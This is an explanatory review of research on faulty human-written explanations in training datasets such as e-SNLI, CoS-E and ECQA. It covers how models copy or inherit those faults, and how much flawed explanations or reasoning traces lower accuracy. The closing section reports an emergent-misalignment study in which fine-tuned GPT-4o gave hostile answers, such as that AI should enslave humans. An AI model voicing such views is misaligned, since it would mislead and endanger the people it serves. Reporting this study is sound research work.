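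Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts are. Leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, mostly because consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. This link may arise because people who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model.

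If the annotator who gave the greeting three different scores had explained each one, they might have called it polite in one explanation, adequate in another and bland in the third. All three comments would be fair, so a fact-checker would find no error. Asking some annotators to rate and explain the same response again weeks later would reveal such inconsistency, but it would cost more than a single round.

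### What NLI error rates can suggest

Error rates in earlier datasets vary too much to support an estimate for HelpSteer3-Preference. The rate was roughly 12% for e-SNLI, an NLI dataset, and 84% for CoS-E, so either would have been a very poor prediction of the other. These rates therefore don't justify concluding, from the e-SNLI figure, that about 4,900 of the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference have a bad explanation.

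Some differences from e-SNLI and CoS-E should reduce errors in alignment data. Alignment annotators usually explain their own choice, unlike the e-SNLI and CoS-E workers. The HelpSteer projects also trained or screened their annotators and had several people judge each pair. Two human reviews would probably have removed filler like CoS-E's sentence about rivers.

Length and difficulty work in the other direction. An e-SNLI explanation is typically a sentence about two short sentences. Explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference average four sentences, and the responses they discuss average nearly 1,500 characters each. If an explanation makes *k* separate claims and each has a probability *p* of being false, then

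probability of at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If each claim had a 3% chance of being wrong (an invented figure) and errors were independent, 3% of explanations with one claim would contain an error, compared with 11.5% of those with four claims and 26.3% of those with ten. Real errors are not independent, since an annotator who misreads a response may get several claims wrong at once. But the calculation shows why error rates for short and long explanations are not comparable unless the judges count errors in the same way.

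The pattern of errors in NLI explanations may carry over to alignment data better than the error rates do. Explanations of entailment, which had to cover the whole hypothesis, were the weakest in e-SNLI. Praising a response as accurate similarly requires checking every claim in it, while saying that it gets the date wrong requires only one check. The contractors who missed bugs more readily than they invented them fit this pattern. If this pattern holds in preference data, auditors should expect more errors in statements that a response is correct than in statements that it contains a particular mistake.

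## Do models repeat the errors in explanations they learn from?

Models readily pick up the style of human-written explanations, including habits that make an explanation uninformative. There is much less evidence that they repeat particular false statements, and many of their errors seem not to come from the training data. A faulty explanation from a model could be a sentence copied from the data, a habit learned from many explanations, or a new mistake. Few studies distinguish between these possibilities.

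### Copying a sentence word for word

In the clearest case of copying, GPT-3 reproduced "rivers flow trough valleys" when its prompt contained CoS-E explanations. The misspelling makes a coincidence very unlikely, but Wiegreffe and colleagues do not say how often such copying happened.

GPT-3 had plenty of chances to copy the sentence. If the sentence accompanies about 4.2% of training questions, the chance that a prompt of *n* examples contains it at least once is roughly

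1 − (1 − 0.042)ⁿ

That is 29% for 8 examples, the fewest in any prompt, and 64% for 24, the most.

Copying an error from a prompt is different from learning one in training. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and its examples are still in the input when the model writes. Training on CoS-E adjusts the weights using thousands of explanations, and the model then has to write new ones without those examples in its input.

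Sun and colleagues trained T5 on CoS-E. In one of their published test examples, the question asks where a teacher doesn't tolerate noise during a test, and the human explanation is the sentence about rivers. T5 wrote "a classroom is a learning place" instead. One example can't show that T5 never produced the sentence about rivers, but it probably did so rarely, because text generators tend to pick the most likely next word. If about 4% of training explanations begin with "rivers", some other first word will nearly always be more likely.

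### Better examples in the prompt

Wiegreffe and colleagues also had raters directly compare the explanations GPT-3 wrote when prompted with crowdworkers' examples to those it wrote when prompted with the researchers' own.

| Dataset | Prefer result from crowdworkers' examples | Tie | Prefer result from researchers' examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 6.9% | 13.5% | 79.6% |
| ECQA | 15.9% | 9.5% | 74.7% |
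| e-SNLI | 30.8% | 26.8% | 42.4% |

The examples clearly matter, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of errors, because the researchers' versions could also differ in length, tone and detail. The ECQA result suggests that such differences had a large effect, since ECQA's explanations are far better than CoS-E's, yet replacing them helped almost as much. Raters also disagreed often, with agreement scores of 0.2 for CoS-E, 0.3 for ECQA and 0.5 for e-SNLI.

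Good examples do not prevent errors either. Jiang and colleagues gave a later version of GPT-3 examples from LiveNLI, whose annotators explained their own labels and made few clear mistakes. One of the researchers then judged 138 explanations the model wrote for 35 other pairs. Only about 60% were plausible and also supported the model's label.

Explanations supported the label least often for contradictions, at 67.8%, compared with 88.2% for the other labels. In one pair, the premise is that a temple to Jupiter stood on a site before the church of Saint-Etienne, and the hypothesis is that the church had a temple to Jupiter and performed rituals. The model labeled the pair a contradiction, but its explanation was only that the text doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true, which is a reason to choose neutral.

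Both experiments used prompting, so they say little about what a model would retain from training on the same explanations.

### What T5 and GPT-2 learned in training

Sun and colleagues trained separate copies of T5 on CoS-E and ECQA. They compared the models' explanations with the human ones on 120 questions, looking at both leakage and background knowledge.

| | CoS-E, human | CoS-E, T5 | ECQA, human | ECQA, T5 |
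|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 45.8% | 37.5% | about 62.5% | 41.7% |
| Leaks the answer | 51.7% | 40.8% | 89.2% | 64.2% |

For CoS-E, the human explanation alone added background knowledge on 34 questions and T5's alone did on 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For ECQA, the counts were 52 and 27, which is unlikely to be chance.

T5 seems to have learned to name the answer options, as ECQA's explanations do, better than it learned to supply facts. The model trained on ECQA leaked the answer much more often than the one trained on CoS-E, and the human explanations in the two datasets differed in the same way. But the ECQA model added background knowledge only about four percentage points more often, compared with a 17-point difference between the human explanations. Raters judged the two datasets in separate comparisons, so these differences are approximate.

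The models also made false statements. When asked what could go on top of wood, the CoS-E model wrote "carpets are made of wood". The human explanation, "Carpets in Chennai", is useless but does not contain this error. The ECQA model also wrote that carpet can be made of wood. Because the two models learned from different explanations, the mistake probably came from T5 itself or the wording of the question.

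Errors also arose because neither model was given the correct answer. The models had to work it out from the question and the options, and a wrong guess led to an explanation of the wrong option. Asked where adults use glue sticks, the CoS-E model wrote that "glue sticks are used at school", although the recorded answer is "office".

*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) tested two versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. One version learned only to write explanations, and the other also learned to predict labels. Three of the researchers rated human and model explanations for 200 examples from each dataset. The researchers split the explanations in ECQA, one of the datasets, by answer option, so each text argued for or against a single option.

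| Source of explanations | Well-formed | Supports the label | Factually correct | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, human | 60.3% | 68.2% | 59.3% | 49.0% |
| ECQA, GPT-2 (explanations only) | 57.3% | 51.3% | 44.3% | 28.5% |
| ECQA, GPT-2 (explanations and labels) | 60.7% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 10.7% |
| e-SNLI, human | 83.3% | 87.3% | 86.0% | 77.2% |
| e-SNLI, GPT-2 (explanations only) | 86.8% | 80.7% | 75.5% | 67.0% |
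| e-SNLI, GPT-2 (explanations and labels) | 83.0% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 68.8% |

Both versions wrote well-formed sentences about as often as the people they learned from, and Kunz and colleagues think the models probably picked up ECQA's sloppy writing. Both did worse than people on every measure of content. But the human ratings are rough, because the raters' agreement on human explanations was close to chance.

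The version that also predicted labels added new information to its ECQA explanations more often than people did, but 63.7% of its explanations flagged as containing new information were factually incorrect. For a question about how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artifacts, it wrote that a person who fears being embarrassed "is called a bad person".

GPT-2 seems to have learned one fault from the human explanations in ECQA. Some of them reject an option by saying only that it is not a correct option, which explains nothing, and GPT-2 wrote the same kind of sentence.

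### A model that outdid its training data

Narang and colleagues got a different result with an 11-billion-parameter T5, about 50 times the size of the one Sun and colleagues used. They trained the model to give an answer and then explain it. Raters accepted 90 of 100 of its e-SNLI explanations, compared with 78 of the human ones. On CoS-E, they accepted 30 of the model's explanations and 16 of the human ones.

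A model can make fewer errors than its training data contains if the workers who wrote the data made different mistakes, because no single mistake is then common enough to become the model's most likely output. The model had also learned from a huge amount of web text before it was trained on the explanations. When Narang and colleagues kept only 100 of CoS-E's explanations for training, the results were about as good as with all of them. The explanations therefore probably taught the model the form of an explanation more than they taught it facts.

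The model still learned some of CoS-E's peculiarities. Its explanations scored 5.17 out of 100 for word sequences shared with the dataset's human-written explanations, while those written by Narang and colleagues scored 0.51. They think the model had learned "spurious characteristics" of the dataset, meaning features that have nothing to do with explaining well, and do not take its higher score to mean that its explanations were better than theirs.

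Raters rejected 70% of the model's CoS-E explanations but only 10% of its e-SNLI ones. The bad human-written explanations in CoS-E may be part of the reason, but commonsense questions are also harder to explain. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train the same model on good explanations of the same questions and have the same raters judge its output.

### Same data, different error rates

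The first models trained on e-SNLI wrote many more faulty explanations than their training data contained. Camburu and colleagues graded the label-first model and two explanation-first models in the same way, giving partial credit and counting only examples where the model predicted the right label.

| Model | Correct explanations |
|---|---|
| Label, then explanation | 34.68% |
| Explanation, then label | 49.8% |
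| Explanation, then label, with attention | 64.27% |

Attention lets the part of the network that writes the explanation look back at individual words in the two sentences.

If the models had reproduced the error rate of the human explanations, roughly nine in ten of their explanations would have been correct. All three models learned from the same explanations, so the gap of almost 30 points between the best and the worst must come from how the researchers built and selected the models. For example, they chose the label-first model's settings based on the accuracy of its labels, not the quality of its explanations.

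Two other tests show how much a model's own limits affect its explanations. Camburu and colleagues trained a model that saw only the hypothesis, and 6.83 of its 100 explanations were correct, although a similar model got 66 of the 100 labels right. They also tried the label-first model on other NLI datasets without further training. Although the training explanations were the same for both datasets, 30.64% of its explanations for correctly labelled examples were correct on SICK-E but only 1.92% on MultiNLI (also called MNLI), where most were nonsense or off-topic.

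Errors in the data may still have caused some of these models' faults. Nobody trained the models on a corrected e-SNLI, so we can't tell how many of the faults would have disappeared.

### Templates and self-contradictions

e-SNLI's workers often explained contradictions with sentences like "One cannot X and Y simultaneously." This is a good reason if the two activities really are incompatible. One of the e-SNLI models used the pattern for a pair about a doctor looking through medical manuals and a man eating a sandwich, and wrote "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously", which is false. The model had learned a sound pattern and filled it badly, so even a dataset without errors could have led to this false statement.

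Templates also persist in newer models. Kunz and colleagues found that GPT-2's e-SNLI explanations often followed clear patterns, such as "not all X are Y" for neutral pairs. GPT-2 used about 9,400 different words in these explanations, compared with 14,935 in the human ones.

A pattern learned from one task's explanations can carry over to a different task. Narang and colleagues trained their large model on e-SNLI's explanations and on CoS-E's questions without explanations, then had it explain CoS-E answers. Asked where one can get a bass fiddle, it correctly answered "music store" and explained, "A bass fiddle is an instrument." In NLI, a sentence like that is often the only fact an explanation needs to supply, but here the explanation also needed to say that music stores sell instruments.

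*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) used e-SNLI's templates to look for a different fault, self-contradiction. It tested the explanation-first model with attention, the best of the three e-SNLI models.

1. They trained a second network to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis.
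2. They took each explanation that the original model gave for the test set and wrote statements that contradict it. To do this, they deleted a "not" or moved the words into another label's template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep."
3. The backwards network proposed a hypothesis that might lead the original model to make the contradictory statement.
4. They gave the original model the same premise with this new hypothesis and checked whether its explanation matched one of the contradictory statements exactly.

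One premise was that a guy is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model explained that snowboarding is done outside. When the hypothesis was just that he is outside, it explained that "Snowboarding is not done outside." It also wrote the explanation "Two women and a man are three women."

The search started from 9,824 test examples and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.51% of the starting examples. That figure measures how often one simple search succeeded, not how many explanations are wrong. A search that also recognised contradictions worded differently would probably find more. The researchers also looked for contradictions by reading the model's output, but found none in three attempts.

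The study does not trace the contradictions to the training data. The model may have learned them from workers who disagreed about a fact, but a model that relies on templates could also contradict itself after learning from consistent explanations. A first check would be to search the training set for both statements in each contradiction.

### How to measure inheritance

In a controlled experiment, researchers could plant a fault in some of the training explanations and count how often it appears in the trained model's own explanations. They could start with a few thousand NLI pairs whose explanations several judges accept, then make a second version with the same pairs and labels in which a share *p* of the explanations contain one fault, such as a reversed implication. They would train the same model on each version several times from different random starts. Judges who did not know which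 version a model had learned from would then grade its explanations of new pairs.

If *f*ₚ is the share of the model's explanations with the planted fault, and *f*₀ is the share after training on the clean version, then

inheritance = (*f*ₚ − *f*₀) / *p*

An inheritance of 0 means the fault does not carry over, 1 means it carries over in full, and a value above 1 means training amplifies it. In a hypothetical example, 20% of the training explanations contain reversed implications, and the share of the model's explanations with this fault rises from 4% to 14%. Inheritance is then (0.14 − 0.04) / 0.20 = 0.5.

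The judges would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large if they read about 125 explanations from each version. They would need to read about 1,900 from each version to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6%.

The experiment would need a few more controls:

- A third training set should replace the same share of explanations with other correct ones, in case rewriting alone makes a difference.
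- The model should receive the correct label when it writes an explanation, so that wrong guesses do not count as inherited faults.
- One version should repeat the same false claim many times, and another should use a different false claim each time. If scattered errors tend to cancel out, only the repeated claim should carry over.

### The closest studies from 2025 and 2026

No published study from these two years appears to have run this experiment on human-written explanations. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) came closest in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They took GSM8K's human-written maths solutions and used a program to plant one of six types of error, such as a wrong calculation, a forgotten step or multiplication in place of division. The share of faulty solutions ranged from 10% to 100%. They made 361 training sets, including a clean baseline, for OLMo-2-1B,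 a small open model.

They then measured the accuracy of the model's final answers, which fell as the share of faulty solutions grew. They did not report whether a model trained on solutions with missing steps was especially likely to leave steps out. Checking this would have taken little extra work, because two of them had already sorted a model's wrong solutions into the same six types when choosing which errors to plant.

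*Shape of Thought* (2025) also mixed flawed reasoning into training data and measured only accuracy, but its flawed reasoning was written by a language model. At the start of training, machine-written reasoning was easier for the model to predict than human-written reasoning, even when all of the machine-written reasoning was flawed (an initial loss of 0.55 to 0.59, compared with 0.86). This suggests that planted errors should come from people where possible.

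Models can learn to follow bad reasoning when trained to do so. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B to continue students' flawed reasoning without correcting it, and the model reached the student's wrong answer 70.2% of the time. However, the model received the start of the flawed reasoning as input, so this does not show that it would make the same mistakes on its own.

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) examined 100 cases in which models trained with explanations got the answer wrong while models trained only on labels got it right. In 57% of them, the model's explanation was illogical. One model explained that Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because "the other person wakes up late", but Jeffrey is the one who wakes up late. The researchers conclude that in such cases the models imitate the form of reasoning without reasoning.

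The most direct evidence that models repeat false statements from their training answers comes from a study where a machine wrote those answers. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) trained Mistral-7B to advise students who want to study abroad, using 2,274 conversations generated by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. A check against outside sources found four confident factual errors in the trained model's answers on healthcare, admissions and scholarships. The original Mistral model made none on the same prompts, and all four errors were in the training answers.

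In a random sample of 40 training answers, between 28% and 40% contained a factual error, depending on how strictly one counts. Four errors are very few. Hosen also compared the trained model with the original, not with one trained on corrected answers, so training on any confident, specific advice might have made Mistral state more false details. But the matches are hard to dismiss, and the same check would work on a model trained on human-written explanations.

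## Do faulty explanations make a model's answers worse?

Faulty explanations can make a model's answers worse, but the measured damage ranges from almost nothing to near-total failure. The damage is greatest when a model is given a misleading explanation just before it answers, or when every explanation in the training data is paired with the wrong example. Long reasoning with a few wrong steps does much less harm, and some models learned more from it than from correct solutions written by people. Most of these experiments used far more errors than people make, so they don't show how much the errors in a dataset like e-SNLI harm a model.

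### Giving the model an explanation with the question

Sun and colleagues trained T5 to answer the commonsense questions that CoS-E and ECQA share. One model learned from questions and answers alone. Others also received human-written explanations as input. The table shows accuracy on 1,221 new questions with five options each. "Shuffled" means the researchers randomly reordered the sentences of each explanation.

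| Explanations in training | Question only | With CoS-E explanation | With ECQA explanation, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 46.1% | 55.0% |
| All of CoS-E | 48.2% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| All of ECQA, shuffled | 38.1% | 67.3% | 96.6% |
| All of ECQA, original order | 31.4% | not reported | 76.3% |

When every training question came with an explanation, the models became less accurate at answering questions without one. ECQA lowered this accuracy more than CoS-E did, although its explanations are far better, so poor quality is not the cause. ECQA's explanations usually name the correct option, so a model that is always given one can find the answer there instead of working it out. When only 5% to 30% of the training questions came with an explanation, the models had to answer the rest without one, and their accuracy on questions alone stayed at about 53% to 55%.

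The order of sentences in ECQA's explanations gives models another shortcut, even when every sentence is true, because the correct option always comes first. A model trained with 5% of the explanations in their original order scored 93.94% on test explanations in that order and 76.66% on shuffled ones. A model trained with the same share of shuffled explanations scored between 86% and 87% on both.

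Faulty explanations lowered scores far more when models were given them at test time than when models were trained on them. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with explanations that T5 generated after training on CoS-E, some of which support a wrong option. A model trained on all of T5's explanations scored 76.74% when given human explanations at test time, close to the 78.46% scored by the model trained on human explanations. When given T5's explanations instead, it scored 43.90%, 13 points below the model that answered from the question alone.

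### What the 47% gain rests on

Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that including only 5% of the explanations in training can improve performance by 47.22%. This figure comes from CoS-E explanations that add background knowledge without leaking the answer, and only 59 test questions have explanations of this kind. Accuracy on these 59 questions rose from 40.68% to 59.89%, a gain of 19 percentage points, or 47% of the starting value. That is a rise from 24 correct answers to about 35, averaged over three training runs with a standard deviation of about three answers.

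The starting value of 40.68% is also too low for a fair comparison. The baseline model was trained only on questions and their answer options, but in this test it also received explanations. The paper describes 40.68% as accuracy without explanations, but its results table contradicts this. The baseline's scores on the four classes of CoS-E explanation add up to 563 correct answers out of 1,221, or 46.1%, which is its accuracy with explanations. Without them it scored 57.0%.

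Sun and colleagues do not report the baseline's score on the 59 questions alone. At its usual accuracy of 57%, it would have answered about 34 correctly, and the gain would be about two questions instead of eleven. Training with all the explanations raised the score to 42 out of 59, so explanations of this kind may well help, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

The abstract also reports a relative gain of 57.14% for ECQA, from 54.95% to 86.35%. This gain covers all the shuffled explanations, most of which name the answer, so it does not control for leakage, although the abstract presents both gains as doing so.

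QuaRTz, a dataset of questions about how one quantity affects another, provides better evidence because Sun and colleagues tested each T5 model on the kind of input it was trained on. Each question comes with a general fact that does not reveal the answer, such as that a denser material weighs more for the same volume. T5 scored 70.88% when trained and tested on the questions alone, and 81.51% when trained and tested with these facts.

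### Explanations from the wrong example

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested whether any extra text helps a model learn as much as the right explanation does. They shuffled e-SNLI's explanations between examples and left the labels unchanged, so the pair about the truck might come with a sentence about a violin.

The models learned from 1,000 examples and gave the label before the explanation. The table shows accuracy on SNLI after training on labels alone, and the change in percentage points after adding explanations, averaged over five runs. BART is a language model from Facebook (now Meta).

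| Model | Labels only | With original explanations | With shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.37% | +0.21 | −4.71 |
| GPT-2 medium | 66.39% | +1.12 | −1.97 |
| BART-large | 84.62% | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| T5-large | 84.03% | +0.26 | −0.67 |

Shuffling lowered the accuracy of all four models, though the drops for BART-large and T5-large are small enough to be due to chance. Because these models give the label first, the damage must have come through the weights that both tasks share. Each training set also contained every example a second time without an explanation, which probably reduced the effect.

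These results allow a rough estimate of how much e-SNLI's own errors lower a model's score. BART-base scored 4.9 points lower with shuffled explanations than with the originals. If the drop is proportional to the share of faulty explanations, an error rate of 12% would lower BART-base's score by about 0.6 points and T5-large's by about 0.1. The true drop could be even smaller, because most faulty e-SNLI explanations at least discuss the right sentences.

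Shuffling also lowered scores on most of the harder tests. BART-base lost 5.6 points on one in which people had edited examples to change their labels. T5-large gained 3 points on HANS, which tests whether models mistake shared words for entailment. That gain means little, because the models trained on labels alone scored only 50% to 53% on HANS, hardly better than guessing between its two labels.

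Accuracy can also fall when the explanations are correct. Ross and colleagues trained BART-large on 1,000 ECQA questions with only part of each explanation. Compared with training on labels alone, adding the part that defends the correct option raised accuracy by 2.2 points, and adding the part that rejects the other options lowered it by 4.1. Cutting the longer texts to the maximum length of the shorter ones did not remove the loss. But GPT-2 medium improved slightly with either part. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a dataset's explanations contain errors.

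Cui and Chen (2023), in *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, replaced the words of explanations with random ones. The model had to decide how two things named in a sentence are related, for instance whether two people are married. People had written one set of explanations for each task, rather than one for each example. The marriage task had 41 explanations, including one that says the couple went on a honeymoon, and the model read every sentence together with each explanation.

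When Cui and Chen trained the whole model, replacing every word in the explanations made no significant difference. But the original explanations had barely helped to begin with. BERT's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66.7 without them and 66.6 with them.

Explanations helped more when the researchers froze BERT and trained only a small classifier on top of it. On the marriage data, explanations raised the score from 52.9 to 63.5. Replacing the explanations with random words lost part of that gain but still beat having no explanations, and on a dataset about diseases, random words did as well as the original explanations. On the marriage data, random words roughly matched the originals once the researchers let training adjust how the model represented them.

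Cui and Chen conclude that explanations help mainly by giving a model extra context. That may be true of their task, but it does not fit the e-SNLI results, where models did worse with irrelevant text than with none. The e-SNLI models had to learn to write each explanation, whereas BERT only had to read a fixed set that it could learn to ignore.

### Explanations of preferences

The strongest effects of faulty explanations come from preference learning, in an experiment with machine-written explanations. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added explanations to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected response *y*₋, DPO computes a margin:

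*m* = β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)]

Here π is the probability that the model currently gives a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before preference training, and β sets the scale. The margin grows as the model shifts towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. With an explanation *r*, the loss for each pair becomes

loss = −log σ(*m*) − γ log π(*r* | *x*, *y*₊ ≻ *y*₋)

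The function σ turns the margin into the probability that *y*₊ beats *y*₋, so the first term is ordinary DPO. The second term trains the same model to explain why *y*₊ is better, and γ sets the weight of this term. The terms are added because Just and colleagues model the joint probability of the preference and its explanation. This equals the probability of the preference times the probability of the explanation given that preference, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

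Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the explanations and then learned from them. With enough training data, the model trained with explanations beat a plain DPO model in more than 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

Just and colleagues then made every explanation faulty and compared the resulting models with ones trained on the original explanations.

| Fault in the explanations | Faulty version wins | Original version wins |
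|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, because the researchers swapped them between examples | under 1% | 99% |
| Incorrect, because the researchers reversed their meaning | 10% | 87% |

Neither comparison includes a plain DPO model, so the table does not directly show that faulty explanations are worse than none. Irrelevant explanations probably are worse, because training with them lost 99 to 1 to training with sound explanations, whereas plain DPO lost by a much smaller margin.

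Irrelevant (swapped) explanations did more damage than false (reversed) ones. One possible reason is that a reversed explanation still discusses the right qualities, such as clarity, while the DPO term keeps pushing the model towards the better response. A swapped explanation trains the model to write about things the prompt never mentioned, and that habit could spread to its responses. The comparison is not exact, because the swapped explanations were detailed and the reversed ones were general.

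Both tests also used only faulty explanations. A human-written dataset would contain both sound and faulty ones, and the experiment does not show whether a dataset in which 10% of the explanations were faulty would do a tenth of the damage, more, or almost none.

### Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

A reasoning trace is a step-by-step solution that a model writes before its final answer. Developers often train smaller models on traces from larger ones and usually discard the traces that end in a wrong answer. Recent experiments suggest that many of these are useful.

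*Shape of Thought* (December 2025) trained small models on solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. People wrote one set of solutions, all correct. Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, wrote the others, including some that it was told to fill with serious errors such as invented formulas. The table shows the best accuracy that the smaller Gemma-2-2B reached on 500 test problems. The starting loss measures how poorly the model predicted the training text before training, so a lower number means the text was closer to what the model would write itself.

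| Training solutions | Starting loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 0.86 | 17% |
| Machine-written, correct final answer | 0.57 | 23% |
| Machine-written, wrong final answer | 0.58 | 19% |
| 25% seriously flawed, the rest with correct answers | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% seriously flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% seriously flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% seriously flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

The 2-point lead of wrong-answer traces over human solutions is only ten problems and could be chance. The lead was much larger on GSM8K, the school maths dataset, at 40% to 29% for the same model and 59% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B. The human solutions were also a weak baseline on the MATH problems. Training Gemma-2-2B on thousands of them did no better than putting four worked examples in its prompt, which raised its score from 12% to 17% without any training.

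A wrong final answer does not mean that all the reasoning is wrong. The researchers read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with correct answers, four had fundamental flaws. One problem is to count the four-course programmes a student can choose from six subjects if each programme must include English and at least one of two maths courses. A trace counted three overlapping cases with three options each and got 9. That is the correct answer, but the correct count is three programmes with both maths courses plus six with exactly one.

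Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found an even smaller loss of accuracy. They had Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, solve each of 3,000 maths problems 16 times. This gave 22,222 solutions with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Models trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on the correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained models. On tests of science, general knowledge and coding, the average difference was about one point.

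They also tested the models on the training problems themselves, where a model that had memorised wrong answers should have done badly. With the standard loss, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base still rose by 21.5 points after training on wrong-answer traces, and by 23.3 points after training on correct ones. However, models produce more wrong traces on hard problems, so the wrong-answer set probably contained harder problems on average, which may have offset some of the damage from the errors.

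*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer advantage for correct answers when a weaker model wrote the traces. The table shows average accuracy over five tests.

| Model trained | Size of the model that wrote the traces | Before training | Wrong answers only | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 billion parameters | 30.7% | 43.8% | 50.8% |
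| Qwen2.5-14B | 7 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14 billion | 38.9% | 55.9% | 59.8% |

Wrong-answer traces still produced most of the gain, but correct ones did 3 to 7 points better. The weaker model attempted each problem only once, so the two sets covered different problems and may have differed in size. These differences, rather than errors, may explain part of the gap.

### Is closeness to the model's own writing the reason?

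*Shape of Thought* proposes two reasons why training on flawed traces can work better than training on human solutions. Many of the traces' steps are correct, and their text is closer to what the model would write, which makes it easier to learn from.

To test the second reason, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, higher than with the larger model's own correct traces. But paraphrasing made the text only slightly more predictable, lowering its perplexity from 4.00 to 3.87. The paraphrases may also have helped in other ways, such as by making the layout more regular.

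How close the text was to the model's own cannot explain the differences among the machine-written sets. Traces with correct answers, wrong answers and serious flaws throughout had almost the same loss before training, but training on them gave accuracies of 23%, 19% and 8% respectively. The untrained model scored 12%, so the seriously flawed traces lowered its accuracy even though they were close to its own text. Closeness seems to help a model learn from a text, even when the text makes its answers worse.

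Yu and colleagues propose instead that the traces mainly teach a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and continuing step by step. In support, they trained larger Qwen3 models only on problems those models could already solve, and accuracy on other problems rose about as much as after training on a random selection of problems. This explanation also accounts for why a wrong number in one step does little harm.

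Neither account applies easily to a one-sentence human-written explanation. A 20-step trace with one wrong step still has 95% of its steps right, but a one-sentence explanation whose only claim is false has no correct part. A model can also learn little from one sentence about how to organise a long solution.

Closeness could still matter for short explanations, since people phrase them differently from models. The shuffled e-SNLI explanations don't show whether it does, because they kept the originals' style but were both irrelevant and harder to predict from the input. A cleaner test would compare sound and faulty versions of the same explanations, each in the original wording and in a model's paraphrase that keeps any fault. If closeness mattered more than correctness, the paraphrased faulty explanations would lead to better answers than the sound originals.

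Closeness would be a poor guide to quality in any case. The explanation "The man is touching a truck because the premise shows that he is" repeats words from the input, so it should be easy for a model to predict, but it gives no reason for the answer.

The best evidence on short human-written explanations suggests that errors in them make a model's answers worse. Misra and colleagues planted errors in GSM8K's solutions, which usually have only a few steps, and accuracy fell as the share of faulty solutions grew. But their program made only one kind of mistake in each training set, whereas people make many kinds, whose effects may partly cancel out.

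### Harm to accuracy and reliability

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a wider test of whether explanations help at all. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without explanations before the answer. The explanations greatly improved accuracy in maths but reduced it on 11 of the 18 tasks. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer, so errors in the training data are not the obvious cause of the lower accuracy.

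They then replaced each explanation with a row of meaningless markers of the same length, and the harm disappeared. They conclude that the content of the explanations caused the harm, not the extra length. But a row of markers is much easier to learn than real sentences, so it interferes less with learning the answer. The test therefore does not show whether the harm came from bad content or from having to learn to write any explanation at all.

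In 23 of the 100 failures the researchers examined, the model only repeated the question as its explanation, then gave a wrong answer. This happened mostly in simple classification tasks, where there is little to explain. Empty explanations may therefore be common in such tasks even when the training data are otherwise sound.

The effect on reliability was more favourable. A reliable model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To measure how far a model falls short of this, the researchers sorted its answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

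calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Calibration error was lower with explanations than without them on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks that improved most, four of them in maths, the average error fell from 0.506 to 0.059. But calibration and accuracy rose and fell together across tasks, with a correlation of 0.97. Where explanations lowered accuracy most, they also made the model's confidence less reliable, so users would have had less warning of the extra mistakes.

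### From wrong answers to wider misbehaviour

Testing a model only on the kind of task it was trained on may not reveal all the damage. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without mentioning the weakness. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans.

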